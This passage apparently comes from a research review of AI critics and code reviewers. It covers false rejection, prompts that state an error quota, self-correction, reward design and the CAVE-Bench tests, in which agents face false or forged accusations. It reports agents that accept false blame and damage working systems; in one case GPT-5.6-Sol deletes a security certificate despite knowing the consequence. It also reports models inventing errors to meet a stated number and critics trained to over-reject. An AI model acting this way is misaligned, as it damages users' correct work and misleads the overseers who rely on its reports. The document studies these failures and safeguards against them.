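Farrag's search concentrated on rejected programs, and Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, warn that rechecking only the cases where reviewer and label disagree can move labels only in the reviewer's favour. They rechecked all 90 labels in their own test, in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. Eight patches were relabelled from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Seven of the eight had been marked wrong because the failing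 test required a detail that the task never specified, such as the name of a helper function. Even with the new labels, most of the models' 27 false alarms concerned behaviour that Django's official fix shares, so whether that behaviour counts as a fault depends partly on what the project will accept.

A benchmark can also overcount false alarms if it lists too few of the real faults. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, had 80 engineers check 2,145 comments that models had written about real code changes. Their checks added 1,114 valid issues to the 391 from the original human reviews. A test that treated the human comments as complete would score all of those additions as false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own scoring, which counts only the errors that the experimenters planted and so treats a correct report of a mistake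 that was already in the document as a false positive.

Bad tests can also distort results in the other direction, by rejecting a working solution so that a reviewer that accepts it appears to have missed a bug. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed in that programming benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions.

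### What the explanation and the fix are worth

In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It explained that calling the function with 35 and 21 led to a call with 14 and 21, which then repeated forever. Its fix swapped two arguments, and the repaired function returned 7. A programmer could check the explanation and the fix in a minute or so, which makes them much more useful than a rejection alone.

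Most of the explanations and fixes were good. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program with the explain-and-fix prompt, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of 3,643 reviews, and in 85.1% of reviews on the tasks with the strongest tests. The explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of reviews, according to model judges. No person checked those judgements, but the judges caught all 30 control explanations that Farrag had rewritten to blame a line that did not contain the bug.

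Jin and Chen had found weaker explanations. When their models correctly rejected a program, the explanation described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of cases but matched the benchmark's category for the bug in only 38% to 75%. The two results measure different things, because a model can point to the faulty line and still call the bug "missing logic" when the benchmark's category is "value misuse". The line probably matters more to a programmer than the category.

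The table shows what a team could expect from 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, at Farrag's corrected rates.

| | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Precision | 75% | 65% |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |

The team gets about nine working repairs for two extra false alarms. That seems worthwhile if a programmer reads the reviews, though Farrag did not measure how much time the repairs save or the false alarms waste. If an automatic check uses only the verdict, the extra false alarms bring no benefit. The number of extra false alarms also depends on the labels. It is 3.4 if programs that fail only at numeric limits count as correct, and 4.9 with the audited labels.

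Farrag suggests asking for a bare verdict first, then asking for the explanation and fix in a second request only when the answer is no. This may avoid most of the problem, because the second request could not affect a verdict the model had already given, but Farrag did not test it.

### When the fix breaks working code

A false alarm does more damage if somebody applies the proposed fix. Farrag ran 406 fixes the models had proposed for programs labelled correct in the audit, and 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run. Excluding programs that later proved defective, 35 of 121 fixes (29%) failed in one of these ways, with a wide interval of 14% to 44%. Some of the failures were trivial, such as a changed method name. At these rates, a team that automatically applied every fix to the 100 submissions above would repair about nine buggy programs and break one or two working ones.

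The balance between fixing programs and breaking them is worse when there is less to repair. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers solutions to 116 competitive-programming problems. The reviewer had to return either the original program or an improved version, without running any code. Between 2.6% and 11.2% of the tasks went from passing to failing, depending on which model wrote the solution and which reviewed it.

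When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 21 and broke 6. When it reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. One reason is that 33 of GPT-5.5's solutions were faulty to begin with, compared with only 10 of Claude's. But GPT-5.5 also broke a larger share of Claude's working solutions (12%) than of its own (7%).

### Does running the code help?

Many requirements include examples of what a function should return. Farrag ran these examples and showed the models the results before they answered the explain-and-fix prompt. False rejection on the audited labels fell by 1.5 points, to 14.4%, which is still above the verdict-only rate. With the corrected labels, the fall was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement may be small because a program can pass the examples and still fail on other inputs, so the results provide little evidence against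 an objection about one of those inputs.

Letting the reviewer run code did not solve the problem either. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18%. It issued commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it tested whether the repair worked but not whether the original was broken.

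Jin and Chen proposed a more systematic use of execution, which they call a fix-guided verification filter. It applies only when the model rejects a program and supplies a fix. The filter runs the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates from the requirement.

| Result | Filter's decision |
|---|---|
| Both pass and give the same outputs | Accept: the fix changed nothing |
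| The original passes and the fix fails | Accept: the fix introduced a fault |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Reject: the fix repaired a real fault |
| Both fail | Ask the model again, up to twice, then keep its original verdict if the matter is unresolved |

In their tests, the filter cut average false rejection with the explain-and-fix prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose by at most 2.5 points for any model on any benchmark. Some rise is expected, because the filter will accept a buggy program if the tests miss the bug and the model reports it correctly but repairs it incorrectly.

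These results call for caution because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code would not have, and because those tests never ran on MBPP. When Farrag reran the filter with working tests, it lowered false rejection on the audited Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. The rates were the same when the filter used only the examples printed in the requirements. So it does not seem to need hidden tests, as long as the requirement includes runnable examples.

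The filter reversed only 62 of the 195 apparent false rejections, which seems much weaker than the original result, partly because many of the remaining rejections were correct. In 82 cases, the filter kept the rejection because the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs. Farrag found that the requirement allowed the input in 64 of these cases, and supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct" program's in only two. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs with no known defect, which suggests that it removes about half of the genuine false rejections, though the sample covers only 29 programs.

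Evidence from larger pieces of software is less encouraging. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) applied a prompt inspired by Jin and Chen's filter to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. False findings fell from 2.14 to 1.92 per request, and precision rose only from 72% to 73%. Another model that simply checked the findings did equally well. The prompt was not an exact copy of the filter, so these results are weak evidence of how the original would perform on pull requests.

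### How much of the effect survived

| Study and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag, original labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag, audited labels, with Java | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

When Farrag used the same programs, labels and scoring as Jin and Chen, the rise was already down to 5.4 points, so bad labels are not the main reason the two studies differ. The models, sampling settings and system prompt had all changed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects, although better models are an obvious candidate. The labels matter more for the absolute rates and for the further drop from 5.4 points to 2.2.

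On the audited labels, false rejection still rose for all six models, by between 2.6 points (GPT-6 Luna) and 8.3 points (Qwen 3.8 Flash). In every row of the table, the models rejected roughly one and a half times as many correct programs when they also had to explain and fix the faults they reported. The absolute increase is therefore likely to be larger for a critic that already raises many false alarms.

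Stronger models may be less susceptible, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. On the audited labels, the rise was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. It was 2.1 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

The gain in bugs caught almost disappeared in Farrag's test. Jin and Chen's models had missed 11.5% of buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt, which left room for a stricter prompt to improve the result. On the corrected labels, Farrag's models missed only 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8% with the explain-and-fix prompt. But these programs were short functions, mostly with planted bugs. Shen and colleagues' models accepted at least 45% of the wrong Django patches at every effort setting, so asking for an explanation and a fix could have a larger effect on missed bugs in patches like those.

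## What happens when a critic is told that errors exist, and when others act on its findings?

A prompt to "find the errors" assumes that there is at least one, unlike a prompt to "check whether there are errors". "Find five errors" also sets a quota, so a critic that finds only two real errors must invent three more to comply. In an experiment on English grammar, telling GPT and Claude models that errors existed made little difference, but stating a number largely determined how many errors they reported. A false report does further harm if somebody acts on it, and recent experiments show that models often damage correct work in response to false criticism, including their own.

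### The effect of stating a number

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each passage. The neutral prompt was "Does this text have any grammatical errors? If yes, list them." A second prompt stated that the text contained errors. The other three prompts each gave an exact number of errors, which was correct in one, two too high in another and two too low in the third.

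Telling the models that errors existed changed the average number of errors each one reported by less than one. The change was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each reported about 0.6 more errors. The effect was probably small partly because all five conditions already included the same general instruction to list every error found. Every passage contained errors, so the experiment did not test whether telling a critic that errors exist would make it invent faults in flawless text.

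The stated number of errors mattered much more. Raising it from two below the true count to two above it led the GPT and Claude models to report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors in the same passages. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, but they reported two to three errors too few under every prompt. Their small change may therefore reflect a general tendency to underreport errors rather than an ability to ignore the stated number.

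In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one under the neutral prompt, "theirselves" for "themselves". When the prompt claimed there were six errors, it repeated that correction and added five complaints that Yang judged unsupported, four of them about spaces before punctuation. It still missed the other three errors.

### How a number inflates the score

Some tests score a critic by comparing the number of errors it reports with the number that people marked. If the critic reports r errors and the text contains n, the count-based F1 score is

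F1 = 2 × min(r, n) / (r + n).

The score is 1 whenever the two numbers match, even if every reported error is false. Suppose a text has four errors and a critic correctly identifies only one of them, whatever the prompt.

| Prompt | Errors reported | Real errors among them | Count-based F1 | F1 for errors actually found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are there any errors?" | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "There are exactly four errors" | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

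The critic has added two false reports and received a perfect score. Similarly, telling GPT-5.4 the correct number of errors raised its count-based score from 0.58 to 0.99, while its score for locating the errors stayed at 0.20. A number that was two too high still raised the count-based score to 0.82, the score a program would get by repeating that number without reading the text.

Yang's first version of the paper covered 143 passages and 4,290 responses, and reported "F1 inflation" of up to 0.79. Yang later removed 20 passages that ran across the boundary between two essays, which left 3,690 responses. The 0.79 figure is the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores when the prompt gave the correct number, and the gap was already 0.38 under the neutral prompt. The two scores follow different matching rules, so the size of the gap means little by itself.

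A better measure is how much each score changes when the prompt gives the correct number. Yang had the models correct 83 passages and compared their edits with those of two human annotators. On average, the count-based score rose by 0.22 and the score for correct edits by only 0.04.

All six models scored best at locating errors when the number they were given was two too low, at least under the most lenient matching rule. That score gives precision more weight than the share of errors found, so it favours a model that reports only the errors it is surest of. A limit such as "report at most three problems" may therefore do less harm than a quota, but Yang did not test one.

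### Models that criticise their own answers

In self-correction, the same model writes the answer, criticises it and revises it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a one-sided request: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then told the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found.

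After one round, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second round. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man's yogurt would cost $75 over 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it wrongly reported a calculation error and changed the answer.

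The one-sided wording does not fully explain the fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues told two other models that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and accuracy on school mathematics still fell, from 91.5% to 88.0% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 62.0% to 43.5% for Llama 2. Each model answered only 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's drop is just seven answers, but Llama 2's is 37, which is far too large to dismiss.

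In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the same one-sided request on college-level materials science problems. They tested five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, none of which reasons at length before answering. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. The models made roughly one in ten of the initially correct answers wrong. In 69.6% of those cases, the main cause was a false criticism of the original answer. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where more answers were correct to begin with.

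Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues got better results with a more balanced prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026). They called the critic "strict" and "skeptical" but told it not to assume the answer was right or wrong. The critic had to identify a specific mistake before objecting and could reply "No errors found." On about 500 difficult short-answer reasoning questions, accuracy rose for all five models, by 1.4 to 11.7 points.

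Despite those gains, self-correction also made many correct answers wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 28.8% of answers right, then changed 6.8% of all its answers from right to wrong, losing nearly a quarter of its correct answers. Mistral Large and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about the same share, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 0.5%. Claude still gained overall because it had so many wrong answers to fix. If it spoiled and fixed answers at the same rates on easier questions, self-correction would lower its accuracy whenever more than about 37% of its first answers were right.

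Claude turned none of its correct answers into wrong ones on a type of logic problem where a model can check a proposed solution one condition at a time, and its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. The prompt again asked for a strict and sceptical critic, but it also told the critic to go through every condition. When a task has no single right answer, a model may revise almost every time. In the word game Codenames, Claude changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

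Neither study isolates the effect of neutral wording, because the models and questions also differ from those of Huang and colleagues. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also concludes that newer models are increasingly able to correct themselves, although each further round helps less.

### Critiques that cite things that are not there

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. In graph colouring, one of these puzzles, the solver must colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, criticised it and tried again if the critique rejected it, for up to 15 rounds.

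The critiques often cited connections that did not exist in the graph, and often missed the real violation. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (95.8%). The paper calls these rejections false negatives. GPT-4 also rejected 93.5% of the incorrect colourings, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct colourings from incorrect ones. When GPT-4 acted as its own critic, the share of graphs coloured correctly fell from 16% to 2%.

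Using a reliable program's verdict instead of GPT-4's raised the figure to 38%, even though the program reported only whether the answer was right. Asking GPT-4 the same question without feedback, up to 15 times or until the program accepted an answer, did just as well, at 40%. The improvement came from reliable verdicts and repeated attempts, and the content of the criticism added little.

GPT-4 was a better critic in Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a required arrangement. It rejected 15.5% of correct plans and 81.4% of incorrect ones, and self-criticism raised the share of puzzles solved from 40% to 55%. But in a version that disguised the names of actions and objects, it rejected 97% of correct plans, and the share solved fell from 4% to zero.

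Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, returned to the ordinary and disguised versions of Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each action in turn, their critic had to look up the required conditions, check whether they held and write down the resulting state. Self-criticism raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when five critiques voted on each plan. On the disguised version, the share rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with voting. In their analysis of a larger set of ordinary puzzles, the critic very rarely rejected correct plans, and its main error was now accepting faulty ones.

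The newer model and the example plans in its prompt probably account for part of the difference from GPT-4. But the checking instructions also mattered, as Bohnet and colleagues showed by removing them while keeping the same model. On the larger set, self-criticism raised the share of problems solved from 55.7% to 79.5% with the full instructions, but only from 56.1% to 57.5% with a general request to evaluate the plan. The process also stopped much sooner with the general request, which suggests that the critic was accepting plans too readily. So a vague request for criticism can lead a critic to miss errors instead of raising false alarms.

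### When the recipient gives way

A critic's error damages correct work only if the recipient acts on it. If a critic wrongly flags a share F of correct work, and the recipient damages a share D of the flagged pieces, the share of correct work damaged is F × D. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 135 out of 900 correct pieces. Given the same reports, a recipient that damages one in eight of the flagged pieces will damage about 17, and one that damages six in ten will damage 81.

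The self-correction experiments cannot measure D cleanly. Huang and colleagues told the model to improve its answer, and Stechly and colleagues' procedure required a new attempt after every rejection. Neither setup gave the model a clear way to dispute the criticism and keep its answer.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests the recipient of criticism separately from the critic by making every criticism false. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can edit files and operate software. In some tasks, the agent takes over correct work along with records that support it. In others, it does the work and verifies it itself. The agent is then told that the work caused a later problem, but not how to fix it. The records give the agent reasons to keep the work, but the fact that would refute the accusation is somewhere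 it cannot look, such as a provider's private dashboard. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

The accusations took several forms. A teammate might claim that a firewall rule was blocking a partner, or the agent might receive a forged security notice about an unsafe software component. Some tasks placed the criticism in the project's instruction file, sometimes with a claim that the agent had a habit of making such mistakes. Others used a misleading error log, or notes in which the agent seemed to doubt its earlier work. Some accusers also claimed authority, stressed urgency or repeated the complaint after the agent replied.

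Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They replayed later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to a website, and counted a run as damaging if any event failed. Another model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame, and its labels matched those of experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it accepted the blame | Runs in which it damaged the work |
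|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

What an agent says does not reliably predict what it does. Kimi K3 and Hy3 accepted the blame equally often, but Hy3 did damage in more runs. Claude Opus 5 rarely accepted the blame, and in 59% of its damaging runs it had already cited the evidence supporting the work. Qwen 3.5 9B usually accepted the blame before doing damage.

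In one example, a manager wrongly blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable encrypted connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

The source of the accusation also mattered. When the accusation appeared in the project's own files, agents accepted the blame and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. Agents that had just verified the work themselves used the evidence to resist the accusation about seven percentage points less often than agents that had inherited the work, although they did slightly less damage on average.

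The coding agent running the model also changed some results. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48% to 50% of runs in each of the four agents the researchers tried.

### What made agents hold firm

Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 across the four coding agents. Without any safeguard, the two models damaged the work in 41.9% of runs.

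This fell to 13.2% when a written rule required the agent to present new evidence that it could check in its workspace before deleting or reversing verified work. A software gate reduced damage to 11.9% by blocking such actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. The lowest figure, 10.8%, came from a gate that activated only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence. The written rule was slightly better than either gate at stopping agents from accepting the blame, but the gates could still prevent damage after an agent had accepted it.

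These safeguards may look better than they are because every accusation in the benchmark is false. An agent that ignored all criticism would do no damage and get a perfect score. The written rule is also unusually well suited to these tasks, since it lets the agent act only on evidence in the workspace, and the decisive evidence is deliberately kept elsewhere. If an accusation were true but the proof lay outside the workspace, the rule would stop the agent from repairing a real fault. Mao and colleagues note that their design could include justified accusations, which would show how often the safeguards block necessary repairs.

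## What do rewards for finding problems teach a critic?

A reward affects how sure a critic needs to be before it reports a flaw. If the critic is rewarded for each real flaw and not penalized for false ones, its best strategy is to report anything that might be a flaw. Results from training are mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT reported fewer invented flaws than ChatGPT, but two small code models that were heavily rewarded for proving bugs came to reject about half of all correct programs. No controlled experiment seems to have isolated the effect of rewarding detection alone.

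### When is a suspicion worth reporting?

Suppose a critic suspects a flaw and thinks it is real with probability p. If it reports the flaw, it earns a points when the flaw is real and loses b points when it is not. If it stays silent, it gets nothing. Reporting earns pa − (1 − p)b on average, which is more than zero when

p > b / (a + b).

| Penalty for a false report | Report when the flaw is at least this likely |
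|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | Any chance at all |
| Equal to the reward (b = a) | 50% |
| Three times the reward (b = 3a) | 75% |

If b = 0, a critic with ten suspected flaws, each 10% likely to be real, would report all ten. On average, one would be real and nine would be false. If b = a, the critic would report none.

Now add a reward r for correctly passing sound work, and assume for simplicity that the suspected flaw is the only one the work could have. Silence then earns (1 − p)r on average, so the threshold rises to

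p > (b + r) / (a + b + r).

The penalty b and the reward r for passing sound work affect this decision in the same way. For instance, the threshold is 50% both when b = 0 and r = a and when b = a and r = 0. In training, however, a critic can earn r only if some of the work it sees is sound, while it can lose b by inventing a flaw in any work.

The rule resembles one that Chow published in 1970 for deciding whether to answer or abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) applies Chow's rule to the training of language models. Trębacz and colleagues use a test of the same form to decide whether to show a finding to a programmer, with an extra term for the effort of checking it. If that effort is worth v points, the threshold is (b + v) / (a + b). With a = b = 1 and v = 0.5, a finding must be at least 75% likely to be real to be shown.

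This arithmetic concerns only the criterion. Training might also raise d′ by helping a critic judge which suspicions are real. A model in training becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that earned more reward. It does not calculate thresholds, so it may end up far from the best policy.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and an answer, quotes parts of the code and comments on what is wrong with them. The work built on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), which trained models to imitate human criticisms of summaries. CriticGPT's training added reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI also used for ChatGPT, in which a model learns to produce responses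 that people would rate highly. The training process had four steps.

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited it to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor was also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code: three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. For each, the contractor rated whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and then gave an overall score.
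3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. OpenAI trained the critic with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT's training was only partly one-sided. Its prompts asked for problems, and most of its training code contained an inserted bug, so it could rarely earn a reward for recognising sound code (r was close to zero). But its reward did penalise false reports (b was positive), because OpenAI told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate and concise and avoided nitpicks.

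One advantage of inserting bugs was that contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a specific bug in mind. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. But training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

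### Did CriticGPT see more or object more?

On code with naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier rater had caught, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 62.8% of the time and to those of ChatGPT 62.7% of the time. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either model did.

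CriticGPT produced fewer invented flaws and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but many more than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues plot these rates without giving the numbers, and call the absolute rate "still quite high". In one example, a function should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checks only that the file's path begins with those characters, so it would also open files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security flaw. It also criticized the function for opening files in read-only mode, although the task description didn't include writing to them.

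There is good evidence that training made CriticGPT better at finding real bugs, and that its lower rate of false reports did not come only from objecting less readily. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone was more conservative than ChatGPT, with higher precision but less comprehensive critiques of naturally occurring bugs. However, ChatGPT had also had more training, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of computation to CriticGPT. CriticGPT beat this version on both precision and the share of bugs caught, whereas a change in threshold alone would normally improve one at the expense of the other.

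All the code in those comparisons had a known bug, so they don't measure how often CriticGPT would reject correct code. Two other experiments come closer to measuring that.

In the first, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found serious problems that people had missed, though the comparison is not quite fair because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. About three-quarters of its objections did not reveal a serious problem, though some may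 have identified real but minor ones.

The second experiment used pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The critic was an early version, and the bugs may have been too hard for it to find. Still, false criticism of correct code could do the most harm in this experiment, and critics did not show the advantage they had shown on buggy code.

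### A bonus for longer critiques

Critics that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more flaws also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to adjust the balance between catching real flaws and inventing false ones without retraining the critic.

Each of CriticGPT's comments starts with a quotation from the code. By inserting the marker that opens a quotation, the researchers could force the model to write another comment. The procedure generates four versions of the critique, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces a further comment on each. After four rounds there are 28 candidates (four from the first round and eight from each of the others). It then picks the one with the highest value of

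reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages.

The number m is a bonus for length. Four settings of m gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. McAleese and colleagues normally used the setting that averaged four.

Under the threshold rule, a larger bonus should bring more false reports. Suppose the reward-model score adds a for each real flaw reported and subtracts b for each false one. A bonus of m for every comment, true or not, would then lower the threshold to (b − m) / (a + b). With a = b = 1, a bonus of 0.5 would lower it from 50% to 25%.

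The results followed this pattern, with short critiques that contained fewer false claims and nitpicks at one end of the curve and more comprehensive but less reliable critiques at the other. The same search made ChatGPT more comprehensive too, but ChatGPT did not reach high precision at any setting, which is further evidence that CriticGPT's training did more than move its threshold. McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve would be best for training other models, because testing each point would have required a separate round of data collection and training, which was too expensive.

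Contractors working with CriticGPT started from a critique it had written. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques had fewer invented flaws and nitpicks than equally comprehensive critiques by CriticGPT alone, but more than critiques by people working alone. Raters preferred the edited critiques to unassisted human ones 60.4% of the time. However, OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented flaw.

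### Do raters reward critiques for sounding perceptive?

When people supply the reward, they penalise a false report only if they recognise that it is false. If they believe it, the critic earns the same reward as for a real flaw. Suppose the reward for a real flaw equals the penalty for a recognised false report (a = b). If raters recognise every false report, the critic maximises its expected reward by reporting only flaws that are at least 50% likely to be real. If they recognise three-quarters, the threshold falls to 33%. If they recognise only half, the gains and losses from false reports cancel out, and the critic should report everything.

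Saunders and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well people filter criticism. Their critic always produced a criticism, even of a perfect summary. Separate scores estimated whether the summary had any flaw and whether a given criticism was helpful. In the main experiment, evaluators saw up to eight criticisms, with a helpfulness score for each. Evaluators working alone criticised 54% of the model-written summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the critic's help, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

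The lower ratings could mean that the evaluators had noticed more flaws or that the critic had made them unduly harsh. Saunders and colleagues tested this with summaries that people had written to contain a hidden flaw. Evaluators found that flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the evaluators' criticisms valid when the evaluators had help and 73% when they did not. The critic therefore helped evaluators find more flaws with little loss of precision.

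However, the number of invalid criticisms also rose because there were more criticisms overall. The figures imply about 0.34 more valid criticisms per summary and 0.16 more invalid ones. Minor criticisms, some of which Saunders and colleagues call nitpicky, increased the most. Every summary in this test contained a deliberate flaw, so the result does not show how evaluators would respond to false criticism of a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that such criticism may look just like good criticism of a poor summary.

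Older research suggests that people can mistake negativity for insight. The Dish (2014) recounts that in the 1980s, the psychologist Teresa Amabile showed 55 students positive and negative versions of two book reviews. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent, though less kind. According to the abstract of Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), this happened even when independent judges had found the positive review better and more forceful.

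Length can have a similar effect. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, evaluated ten reviews of papers. Each person saw either the original or a version padded with words that added nothing. The padded versions scored higher, with a test statistic of 0.64, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

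Neither experiment involved language-model critics, and the evidence from CriticGPT points partly the other way. OpenAI attributes raters' preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and invented flaws. But OpenAI explicitly told its raters to favour accuracy and concision, and gave them a description of a real bug to look for. A critic trained on casual ratings, without either safeguard, could learn to sound perceptive rather than to be accurate. This worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

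### What happens when proven bugs pay more?

The cleanest test of a detection reward would train two copies of the same critic on the same work, rewarding one only for finding faults and the other also for recognising sound work. It would then measure false rejection and false acceptance in both. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment comes closest, because they kept the models and programs the same and changed the size of the reward for a proven bug.

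Two small code models were trained on short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one inserted bug. A model could answer "correct" and receive a fixed reward, even if the function was buggy. Or it could answer "buggy" and give an input that it predicted would make the function fail. It then received a different reward if the function failed on that input, and nothing otherwise.

Before this training, the models' proposed inputs exposed the bug in a buggy program a little over 70% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov used this rate to express the rewards as a ratio. At a ratio of 3, trying to prove a bug in a buggy program initially earned three times as much reward on average as answering "correct". The table shows the share of correct programs that each model called correct.

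| Model | Before training | After 100 steps, ratio 2 | After 100 steps, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At the higher ratio, the models caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs. But if 10 of 100 submissions were buggy, they would raise about nine true alarms and 43 to 50 false ones, a precision of about 16%.

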